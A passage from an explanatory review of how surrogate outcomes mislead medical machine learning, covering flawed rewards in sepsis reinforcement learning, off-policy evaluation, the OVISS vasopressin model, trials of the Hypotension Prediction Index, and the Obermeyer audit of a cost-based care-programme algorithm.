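| 4 to 3 | +1.523 | +2 |
| 3 to 2 | +1.523 | +2 |
| 2 to 4 | −1.928 | −4 |
| Total | +1.118 | 0 |

The total is about +1.12 because tanh shrinks the rise of 2 more than it shrinks each fall of 1. If the SOFA score stays above zero and does not change, the three small penalties reduce the total to +1.04.

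Survival earns 30 points more than death, so, ignoring discounting, a gain of 1.12 points offsets a fall of 3.7 percentage points in the chance of survival. Five such cycles would take 60 hours and offset a fall of almost 19 percentage points. No doctor could control a patient's lactate this precisely, but the algorithm compares real patients' records, and a record in which lactate drifts down and jumps back up will score better than it should.

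The formula also rewards slow recovery more than fast recovery. It gives 2.00 points when a patient's lactate falls from 6 to 2 in one window, but 6.09 points when the same fall takes four windows.

### Treatment that changes its own reward

The SOFA score measures treatment as well as illness. Under its original rules, a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg and no vasopressor gets one point for circulation. A patient on norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, gets three points at doses up to 0.1 μg/kg/min and four at higher doses.

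If a doctor starts a low dose and nothing else changes, the score rises by two points and the system receives a reward of −0.25. If the doctor withholds the drug and the score stays the same, the reward is only −0.025. The difference of 0.225 is small enough that a fall in lactate of about 0.11 mmol/L would offset it, but the penalty applies every time a doctor starts the drug, before it has had a chance to work. Stopping the drug too soon would immediately earn a reward of 0.25, even if the patient's blood pressure dropped below 70 mmHg again.

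The SOFA changes add up to the difference between the first score and the last, so a patient who comes off norepinephrine before the record ends recovers the lost points, but one who still needs it 48 hours after onset does not. The penalty in *MedGym* also counts against vasopressors, but its designers chose it deliberately and can adjust it. The penalty in the 2017 formula comes from the scoring rules of SOFA, which was designed for another purpose.

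### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that developers can add short-term rewards without changing which policy is best. They give each state a number called its potential, *Φ*(*s*), which might be high for a healthy patient and low for a sick one. The added reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ must be

*F* = *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*)

Over a whole stay, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the two cancel. If the potential is zero once the stay has ended, only −*Φ*(*s*₀) remains, where *s*₀ is the patient's state at the start. Treatment can't change that number, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. According to Riachi and colleagues, this is the only form that guarantees this result without further knowledge of how patients' states change.

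They note that the 2017 reward does not have this form, and each of its parts fails for a different reason:

- Applying tanh to the change in lactate stops the rises and falls from cancelling, as in the table.
- The penalty for an unchanged SOFA score depends on the path. A patient whose score goes 8, 8, 8 loses 0.05 points, while one whose score goes 8, 7, 8 loses nothing.
- The SOFA change is almost right, but the new score has to be multiplied by *γ* before subtracting the old one.

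Developers could have kept the limit on lactate without breaking the rule by applying tanh to the lactate level to get a potential, then taking the discounted difference between potentials. Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death as the potential. That estimate reflects how doctors treated similar patients in the past, so it may be wrong for patients treated under a new policy. However, a poor potential only slows learning and does not change the best policy.

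Breaking the rule removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The policy may or may not have changed, so developers have to check by training with different rewards. Even when the rule is followed, the guarantee covers only the best policy that unlimited data would reveal. With a few thousand patients, a correctly shaped reward can still change what the algorithm learns. Correct shaping also preserves any flaw in the final reward, such as giving the system 15 points for a patient who leaves intensive care and dies a week later.

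### Changing the reward and comparing the results

Few experiments isolate the effect of the reward. One of the clearest that Riachi and colleagues describe is about mechanical ventilation rather than sepsis. In that experiment, Yu and colleagues trained policies to decide when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give. The reward combined stable vital signs, time on the ventilator and successful removal of the breathing tube, with seven adjustable weights.

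Yu and colleagues estimated the reward's seven weights from doctors' decisions in one version and made them all equal in another. The two sets of weights were very different, but the policies were nearly the same. They matched doctors' ventilator decisions 99.6 and 99.7 percent of the time, respectively, and their sedation decisions 54.2 and 53.5 percent of the time. Three other sets of weights, chosen at random, produced policies that matched doctors much less often. Quite different rewards can therefore lead to similar advice, perhaps because their parts tend to improve together, but a developer cannot assume that this will happen. The very high match on ventilation is also weak evidence of quality, because doctors rarely change that setting.

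Nanayakkara compared two rewards based on survival alone, using records from 18,472 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,828 died. One system earned 1 point when a patient left intensive care alive and lost 1 when the patient died. The other estimated the probability of leaving alive:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *h*(*s*, *a*)) × average of max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *h* is the predicted risk of death within the next hour, and *Q* is 1 on release and 0 at death. If the risk is 1 percent in each of the next three hours and the patient is then released, *Q* is 0.99³, or 97 percent. The final reward is still sparse, but the hourly risk gives the algorithm information about the patient's condition before the outcome is known.

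Nanayakkara rescaled both sets of values to run from 0 to 1. In the last 24 hours before a death, the first system's median value was still above 0.75, which would suggest that most of these patients were likely to survive. The second system's values separated survivors from non-survivors much better, which makes them easier to trust. But as Nanayakkara notes, a system can overestimate every value and still rank the treatments correctly. Both systems' recommendations also changed between successive rounds of training, so the reward may not explain some of the differences between policies.

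Wu and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's method and the 2017 method on the same 725 stays. The AI Clinician's recommendations followed the researchers' version of the sepsis guidelines 87 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the 2017 method. But in 2.3 percent of cases, it recommended a high vasopressor dose for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, compared with 1.0 percent for the 2017 method. Besides using different rewards, the two methods represent patients differently and use different algorithms, so the reward may not explain either gap.

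The same researchers found that short-term improvements can mislead even a system that was not trained on the formula. They gave three general-purpose language models access to the simulator and asked four people with emergency-medicine training to check the failures in 241 stays. The models overdosed patients in 7 to 10 percent of the stays. The main pattern was dosing for an immediate recovery in blood pressure without accounting for the later risks of too much vasopressor or fluid.

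### Estimating a policy's value from other doctors' decisions

Developers can't let an untested policy treat patients, so they rely on off-policy evaluation, which the developers of the lung cancer tool did not attempt. The most common form gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is a product over all the decisions:

weight = product of (probability that the new policy chooses the action ÷ probability that doctors choose it)

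If doctors give a high dose to half of the patients in some state and the new policy would give it to all of them, each patient who got that dose has a weight of two. A patient who got another dose has a weight of zero, and one such disagreement removes the patient's whole stay from the estimate.

Raghu and colleagues kept about 3,580 patients for testing. The table shows how many of them would have treatment that matched a fixed policy in all 18 windows, under the simplifying assumption that agreement in one window is independent of agreement in the next.

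| Agreement in each window | Patients who match throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 537 | 7 |
| 80% | 64 | 56 |
| 50% | None (0.01 expected) | 262,144 |

At 80 percent agreement, the estimated death rate for all 3,580 patients is based on only 64 of them, and one more death among those 64 would change it by about 1.6 percentage points. In practice, agreement is not independent from one decision to the next. Patients who need no vasopressors may match the recommendations for days, while those whose condition changes quickly stop matching early and are excluded. The few who remain may therefore include hardly any of the sickest patients, for whom the advice matters most.

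Several methods reduce this instability but have drawbacks. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Doubly robust methods start from a model's prediction of the patient's total reward and use the weights to correct it. When the weights fall to zero, the estimate is just the model's prediction. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that this often happened with their policy. They initially estimated a higher total reward for the policy than for doctors, but they warn that this estimate may not be reliable.

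Which policy scores higher can also depend on the estimation method. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the AI Clinician scores higher than the 2017 method with weighted importance sampling (9.94 against 6.19) but lower with a doubly robust estimate (5.98 against 8.69). Even the doctors' own decisions score 5.27 with one estimation method and 10.82 with weighted per-decision importance sampling, although they need no reweighting.

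The published formula for the per-decision method probably explains much of that gap. In each window, it averages rewards only over patients whose records have not yet ended, so final rewards from long stays count too heavily. Suppose two patients each earn 15 points for surviving, one in the first window and the other in the second. The formula gives 7.5 for the first window and 15 for the second, a total of 22.5, although the average patient earned 15.

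These estimates are of total reward, so a policy can score higher without preventing any deaths if the reward includes lactate. The AI Clinician's estimate avoids this problem because its reward was survival. But Komorowski and colleagues trained policies on 500 different groupings of patients and selected the one with the best lower confidence limit. Even with the lower limit as a precaution, the best of 500 uncertain estimates will usually be too optimistic, so the selected policy needs testing on new patients.

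### Critiques of the learned policies

The 2017 policy recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for the most severely ill patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of such patients. Riachi and colleagues report a more specific explanation from Gottesman and colleagues (2018). Doctors treat nearly all severely ill patients aggressively, and many still do badly, so the algorithm associates aggressive treatment with low rewards. It has almost no records of severely ill patients who went without treatment, so it cannot learn that they would have done worse. Basing the reward on survival instead of lactate would not add those records.

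Raghu and colleagues also compared death rates by how far doctors' doses differed from the recommended ones. Among patients with SOFA scores from 5 to 15, mortality was lowest when the doses agreed, which they took as a sign that the policy might be valid. Among patients with higher scores, agreement was not associated with the best outcomes, and they advise against relying on the model for these patients.

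A useless policy can pass this check. Software that never recommends vasopressors would pass if, for example, doctors gave none to the mildest patients, of whom 5 percent died, a low dose to sicker patients, of whom 15 percent died, and a high dose to the sickest, of whom 35 percent died. Mortality would be lowest where doctors agreed with the software and would rise with the size of the disagreement, because sicker patients received higher doses. A reader of the graph could wrongly conclude that doctors should stop using vasopressors.

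In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the treatments that the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients, rather than relying on an average value. Such a review can expose advice that no doctor would follow, which an average over thousands of patients may hide, but it can't show that plausible advice saves lives. To address the risk of strange advice, Raghu and colleagues kept a later system's policy close to doctors' decisions. This makes the policy safer and easier to evaluate but limits how much it can improve on current practice.

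### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients with septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. They used records from 14,453 patients in four datasets. They trained a model on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 628 others from those hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere in the United States, according to a 2025 summary of the same title from the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM).

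The model recommended vasopressin for 87 percent of patients, while doctors had given it to 31 percent. It also recommended starting vasopressin sooner (a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five) and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (0.20 instead of 0.37 μg/kg/min). These figures come from Lesnick's summary of the study for JournalFeed. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 30 percent of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 would correspond to about 26 percent dying.

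CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* attributes the lower mortality to earlier treatment, but the study (OVISS) was observational, so the difference may come partly from other care. The article quotes critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah, who says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

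#### The OVISS reward

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed critique, in *ABC'S of AI*. Among other rewards, the model they critique lost 20 points when a patient died and earned 1 point when the norepinephrine dose went down. Murray and colleagues praise the heavy penalty for death but warn that small rewards can add up and outweigh it. If survival earns nothing, one extra dose reduction offsets a 5-percentage-point increase in the risk of death.

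A reward for lowering the norepinephrine dose also favours vasopressin, because both drugs raise blood pressure and adding one often lets doctors reduce the other. Murray and colleagues report that randomised trials found this effect on doses, but only low-certainty evidence that vasopressin and similar drugs save lives (relative risk of death 0.95, confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). A model could therefore learn to recommend vasopressin widely because it replaces norepinephrine, whether or not more patients survive.

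Kalimouttou and colleagues tested other rewards, including one that weighted every component equally, but that version made death count for less. They also varied the discount factor between 0.90 and 0.99. Murray and colleagues propose the opposite test, with a penalty for death larger than any possible total of short-term rewards. For instance, if a stay allowed up to 30 dose reductions at 1 point each, the penalty would have to exceed 30 points. If the model still recommended vasopressin for most patients, the dose reward would be a less likely explanation.

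They also criticise the simple rules used for comparison, such as waiting to add vasopressin until the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 μg/kg/min. According to existing guidelines, some doctors add it at 0.25 to 0.5 μg/kg/min. A rule that starts the drug too late is easy to beat, and a model that recommends it for 87 percent of patients may offer little beyond a simple rule to start it early for nearly everyone.

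#### Unmeasured confounding

The OVISS records omitted some important aspects of care, including which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. Doctors who add vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner, which would make agreement with the model look more beneficial than it is. Confounding could also make agreement look less beneficial than it is, because doctors tend to give a second vasopressor to sicker patients.

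Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of at least 1.46 with both the treatment and death, after adjustment for everything in the records. For the confidence limit nearest 1, the usual approximation gives an E-value of about 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically non-significant. Murray and colleagues call this moderate robustness and say that relatively small unobserved differences could influence the results.

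#### Trials of earlier vasopressin

Earlier trials give some support for starting vasopressin sooner. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors in the VANISH trial started it at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 μg/kg/min, and that fewer patients needed kidney replacement therapy. The review still describes the best timing as uncertain.

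The OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, but there appear to be no reported results from a prospective test. Two randomised trials compare earlier and later use of vasopressin without the model. In VASSPR, American hospitals alternate between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine and waiting until it reaches 0.4 (*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* lists a completion date of July 2026 and a July 2027 deadline for reporting results. In a pilot trial, the Cleveland Clinic aims to randomise about 300 adults to early or usual timing, using software built into its record system (FindATrial's *Early versus standard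 timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*).

If VASSPR shows that the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals could adopt it as a simple rule. The OVISS model would then be worth using only if it did better than that rule.

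## Surgery: acting on predicted low blood pressure

Blood pressure often falls during an operation under general anaesthesia, and patients whose pressure falls too low have more kidney and heart damage afterwards. Anaesthetists usually treat low pressure after it occurs. Edwards Lifesciences, an American device company, developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to warn them several minutes before it occurs. In trials, anaesthetists usually respond to the warning using a treatment chart that shows when to give fluids, a vasopressor or an inotrope (a drug that strengthens the heartbeat).

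Although machine learning produces only the warning and doctors wrote the treatment charts, together they still recommend treatment based on a surrogate, the time a patient spends at low blood pressure.

### From a warning to fewer complications

The index is calculated from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. According to *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, Hatib and colleagues chose 23 features of the wave from more than 2.6 million possible combinations. A logistic regression weights these features, adds them up and converts the sum to a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means that mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is more likely to fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. In most trials, anaesthetists are instructed to act when the index reaches 85.

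*Hypotension Prediction Index Software to Prevent Intraoperative Hypotension during Major Non-Cardiac Surgery*, the protocol of a European patient registry, gives the reasoning behind the software. Low blood pressure is a late sign of trouble, so predicting it may allow earlier treatment, and avoiding it may prevent complications.

| Link | How researchers have tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The index gives a useful early warning | Recordings from past operations | Disputed, because current pressure may give the same warning |
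| Anaesthetists treat earlier | Randomised trials | Varies between trials |
| Patients spend less time at low pressure | Randomised trials, mostly small | Usually yes |
| Patients have fewer complications | Larger trials of the index and of pressure targets | No clear benefit |

### The two trials of 2020

Most trials measure low blood pressure as a time-weighted average, which is the depth below 65 mmHg multiplied by the minutes spent there, divided by the length of the operation. In a four-hour operation, 24 minutes at 60 mmHg gives (5 × 24)/240, or 0.5 mmHg. Six minutes at 45 mmHg also gives 0.5 mmHg, although the shorter, deeper fall may be more dangerous.

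Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, randomised 68 patients at one hospital in Amsterdam, of whom 60 completed the trial. The median time-weighted average of hypotension was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it. Patients spent a median of 8 minutes at low pressure with the index and 33 minutes without it. Two patients died, both in the control group, but chance alone would put both deaths there about a quarter of the time.

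Maheshwari and colleagues randomised 214 patients in the same year and found no benefit: median time-weighted average hypotension was 0.14 mmHg in both groups. Their trial was also too small to measure complications reliably. If 7 percent of patients had moderate or severe kidney injury, each group would have had seven or eight cases.

One explanation for the different results is that anaesthetists in the second trial did not always act on the warning. *Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* describes a later analysis of Maheshwari and colleagues' data, in which the index was associated with less low blood pressure when doctors had intervened after an alert. But the trial did not randomise whether doctors intervened. They may have ignored alerts when they were busy with heavy bleeding, for example, and those patients would have had lower blood pressure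 anyway.

The control groups also differed. Maheshwari and colleagues' control patients had a median of 0.14 mmHg, close to the 0.10 mmHg that Wijnberge and colleagues achieved with the index, so there was little low pressure left for a warning to help anaesthetists prevent.

### Less low pressure without fewer complications

Later small trials mostly agree with Wijnberge and colleagues about the effect on blood pressure. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* pools randomised trials and finds that patients spent about 16 fewer minutes below 65 mmHg when the index was used. The true effect may be smaller, because *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* finds signs of publication bias, which arises when trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

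The largest trial of the index, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), measured complications in 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1 percent of patients whose care was guided by the index and 7.0 percent of the others (risk ratio 0.89, 95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49). Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9 percent with the index and 29.7 percent without it.

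This result is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm for the kidneys. The team had planned the trial around a fall in kidney injury from 10 to 5 percent, but the control group's rate was lower than expected. They also did not measure low blood pressure during surgery, relying on earlier trials as evidence that using the index reduces it. If using the index did not reduce low pressure in this trial, we can learn little from the trial about whether preventing low pressure protects the kidneys.

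*Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial in which Habicher and colleagues randomised 150 patients having lung surgery and measured both low blood pressure and kidney injury. Patients treated using the index had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but 5 of 75 had kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 treated without it. Levels of proteins that signal kidney stress did not differ between the groups either. An earlier pilot trial, *Proactive Management of Intraoperative Hypotension Reduces Biomarkers of Organ Injury*, found lower levels of several injury markers with the index, but these markers are also surrogates.

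*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Management guided by the index reduced time below 65 mmHg by about 20 minutes, but the odds ratio was 0.85 for kidney injury (0.64 to 1.13) and 1.10 for complications (0.83 to 1.46). The large trial supplied 70 percent of the patients in the analyses of complications, so the pooled analysis does not independently confirm that trial's result.

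The pressure results are also at high risk of bias, according to the meta-analysis, because anaesthetists knew which patients had the index. They could have watched those patients more closely. Manufacturers' involvement in some trials adds to this concern, and several researchers on the meta-analysis report fees from Edwards.

In November 2021, Edwards began SMART-BP, its own American trial measuring complications within 30 days. It stopped the trial after enrolling 406 patients because staff had not followed the protocol, according to its registry entry, Edwards Lifesciences' *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*. This is another sign that a warning does not reliably lead to the intended treatment.

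### How the training data favoured current pressure

The index's developers trained it on recordings from before episodes of low pressure and recordings from stable patients. They took the stable recordings from periods when mean pressure stayed above 75 mmHg and left out a "grey zone" between 65 and 75. Enevoldsen and colleagues criticised this selection.

Suppose mean pressure is 72 mmHg at 100 moments during surgery, and an episode of low pressure follows 20 of them. The developers would keep those 20 as examples of an approaching episode but discard the other 80 because 72 is in the grey zone. In the training data, every reading of 72 would precede low pressure, although the real chance is 20 percent. A model trained on these data can score well by checking whether pressure is already below 75.

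*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* calls this data leakage, meaning that developers used the outcome to choose the model's input data. It cites a study of 100 patients in which the index and current pressure had a rank correlation of −0.99. Ranking moments from highest to lowest index would give almost the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest pressure.

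The same review reports a pooled AUC of 0.89 for predicting low pressure 5 to 15 minutes ahead. This does not resolve the criticism, because a patient at 68 mmHg is more likely to fall below 65 than one at 90, so current pressure alone would also rank them correctly.

### An ordinary alarm at 72 mmHg

If the index mostly reflects current pressure, an ordinary monitor with a higher alarm setting could replace it. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, compared the two on warning time, the share of alerts followed by low pressure, and the share of episodes missed. The 2025 meta-analysis cites their work for the finding that an index of 85 typically corresponds to a mean pressure of about 72 mmHg. Mulder and colleagues (2024) found that the index and a pressure threshold predicted low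 pressure equally well.

The developers replied with *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the original validation excluded the grey zone. Four of its ten authors worked for Edwards. The paper reanalyses data from nine earlier studies, comparing the original approach, which starts from known episodes of low blood pressure and looks back, with one that looks forward from each reading, as an anaesthetist has to.

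Looking forward in time tests the index more fairly, but it does not change the weights the model learned from the selected data. The 2025 meta-analysis cites the full version of this work when it warns that both the index and simple pressure thresholds produce many false alarms.

Some of those alarms may not be false. If an anaesthetist responds to an alarm and prevents the episode, the alarm looks false. *A comparison between invasive and noninvasive measurement of the Hypotension Prediction Index* tries to correct for this by excluding periods with sudden pressure changes that suggest treatment. This rule could miss a slow drug infusion that raises pressure gradually.

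The index's overlap with current pressure also affects how to interpret the trials. *Hypotension prediction index for prevention of intraoperative hypotension* (Lai, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported a median time-weighted average of hypotension of 0.02 mmHg with the index and 0.37 mmHg without it. But doctors treated control patients only after their pressure had fallen below 65 mmHg. Starting treatment earlier would reduce time below 65 mmHg whether the signal came from machine learning or an ordinary alarm. To separate the effect of the index from the effect of earlier treatment, a trial would need to give both groups the same treatment chart, with one group using the index and the other an alarm at about 72 mmHg.

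### Trials of higher blood-pressure targets

Researchers can test without the index whether higher blood pressure prevents complications. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports two large randomised trials, IMPROVE-multi in Germany and PRETREAT in the Netherlands. An earlier international trial, POISE-3, compared a strategy for avoiding low pressure with one for avoiding high pressure. The two strategies also differed in how doctors managed patients' usual blood-pressure tablets.

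| Trial | Patients | Higher-pressure strategy | Comparison | Main outcome, higher v comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPROVE-multi | 1,142 | Target based on the patient's night-time pressure | At least 65 mmHg | Organ injury, cardiac arrest or death within 7 days: 34% v 31% |
| PRETREAT | 3,247 | At least 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, depending on predicted risk | Anaesthetist's choice | Disability score at 6 months: 17.7 v 18.2 |
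| POISE-3 | 7,490 | At least 80 mmHg during surgery | At least 60 mmHg during surgery | Vascular complications within 30 days: 13.9% v 14.0% |

None of the three trials found a benefit. In IMPROVE-multi, the relative risk was 1.10, and the published figures imply a confidence interval from about 0.9 to 1.3, so a large benefit is unlikely. PRETREAT stopped early because it had little chance of showing a benefit. Its estimated difference in disability was half a point, with a 95 percent credible interval from 1.9 points better to 0.9 points worse (*Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025)).

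PRETREAT used a model's predictions to set blood pressure targets, with higher targets for patients at higher predicted risk of low pressure. But a patient at high risk of low pressure does not necessarily benefit from higher pressure. The same distinction between risk and benefit arose in prostate cancer. The investigators suggest that the targets may have helped some patients in each risk group and not others, leaving no average effect.

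Other evidence is more favourable. The INPRESS trial found less organ dysfunction when doctors set a blood pressure target for each patient. However, the 2025 meta-analysis notes that doctors in the trial's control group tolerated very low pressure and gave vasopressors in separate doses, while the other group received them by continuous infusion. The method of giving the drug may therefore explain part of the result. *Individualized versus conventional intraoperative blood pressure management among major non-cardiac surgery patients*, which pools nine trials with 4,017 patients, finds no significant difference in kidney injury or deaths but 45 percent less delirium after surgery. Delirium matters to patients, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, so the finding needs confirmation.

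These trials weaken the argument that preventing low blood pressure with the index reduces complications. If raising pressure throughout an operation does not reduce complications, removing some minutes just below 65 mmHg probably does little either. The trials do not show that very low pressure is safe, because anaesthetists treated it in the comparison groups too. A warning system might still help if it prevented the deepest falls, but the time-weighted average would not show whether it did, because a short, deep fall and a long, shallow one can produce the same value.

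### Why the association with organ injury is not enough

The association between low blood pressure and kidney injury, which motivates treatment, can be very strong. In *Incidence and risk factors for perioperative hypotension during noncardiac surgery*, a study of 3,000 patients, kidney injury occurred in 30 percent of those with low pressure and 2 percent of those without. But low pressure was also more common in sicker patients and those having emergency surgery, who have a higher risk of kidney injury for other reasons.

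Suppose 1,000 frail patients have a 30 percent risk of kidney injury and 4,000 fit patients have a 2 percent risk, and low pressure does not affect either risk. If 60 percent of the frail patients and 10 percent of the fit ones have low pressure, kidney injury will follow in 18.8 percent of patients with low pressure and 4.8 percent of the others. Low pressure would appear to nearly quadruple the risk, but only because patients with low pressure are more often frail.

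Adjustment cannot fully correct for this, because records rarely describe frailty or the difficulty of an operation well. *Effectiveness of hypotension prediction index software in reducing intraoperative hypotension* cites a large study in which patients' condition before surgery was more strongly associated with heart and kidney injury than their blood pressure during surgery was. Low blood pressure may therefore be partly a sign of danger rather than its cause, as extra heartbeats seem to have been in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial.

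Even if low pressure causes harm, raising it with drugs may not undo that harm. Mean pressure is roughly blood flow multiplied by the resistance of the vessels. With a flow of 5 litres a minute and a resistance of 13 units, the pressure is 65 mmHg. A vasopressor that raises resistance to 16 units brings the pressure to 80, but the organs receive no more blood if flow stays at 5. A patient who is bleeding needs the lost volume replaced, and clinicians could be slower to do that if a drug has already raised the pressure.

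### Possible harm from treating the number

The time-weighted average counts only pressure below 65 mmHg, so it doesn't penalise overtreatment. An anaesthetist who kept every patient at 110 mmHg would score a perfect zero. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial with 99 patients, the index reduced the median time-weighted average from 0.50 to 0.16 mmHg, but patients also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a vasopressor.

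Treatment also increased in the 917-patient trial, where 89 percent of patients with the index and 77 percent without it received drugs to support their circulation. The median dose of ephedrine, the most common of these drugs, was 30 mg with the index and 18 mg without it. Three patients with the index had a cardiac arrest and three had heart injury, while no control patients had either. With so few events, these differences could easily be due to chance.

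Vasopressors can reduce blood flow to some organs, and too much fluid is also harmful, as in sepsis. Fluid volume did not differ between the groups in the 917-patient trial, but in a pilot trial in head and neck surgery, patients monitored with the index received more colloids (fluids that stay longer in the blood vessels) and more inotropes than those given standard care (*Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*). The trials have not shown that this extra treatment causes serious harm, but unless it reduces complications, there is little to justify even a small risk.

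## Care programmes: an audit that found cost standing in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used algorithm. It allocated programme places rather than choosing drugs, but its developers also used a surrogate label. They trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, which insurance claims record, instead of how ill the patient would be.

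### Equal scores, unequal illness

The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

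The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 percent, subsequent care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A developer who checked for racial bias by comparing predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost none.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill they were. Everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap in spending comes from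 other barriers, such as transport and work, and from distrust and discrimination.

A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of illness too, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the records. If Black patients saw doctors less often, they probably had more undiagnosed illness, and the true gap was larger than the count suggests. The blood tests and blood-pressure readings depend less on diagnosis, and they also show a gap.

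To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. No working algorithm could make these swaps, because they rely on illness recorded during the year the algorithm has to predict. The increase therefore shows the size of the problem, and a better label would probably raise the share by less.

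### Retraining on other labels

The team then trained three new models that differed only in their label. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, which care programmes try to prevent. The table shows results for the patients each model scored at or above the 97th percentile, using data held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
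|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none did very badly on the others. The share of Black patients varied much more, almost doubling between the first label and the last. Developers who compared only overall accuracy could have thought the three labels were nearly interchangeable.

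Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Giving the places to the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent. This weakens the case for relying on the treating doctor to catch a recommender's mistakes, as the lung cancer tool's developers do.

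The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Even a perfect prediction of illness would not show who benefits from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The same difference between risk and benefit came up in prostate cancer. The audit showed that cost was a poor measure of illness, but it did not measure how much patients benefited from being enrolled.

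A model's inputs can also cause problems. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of risk factors in the same case. Past spending, for example, helps predict future spending, but unequal access to care distorts both.

### How to audit a label

The same approach works for a treatment recommender, in four steps.

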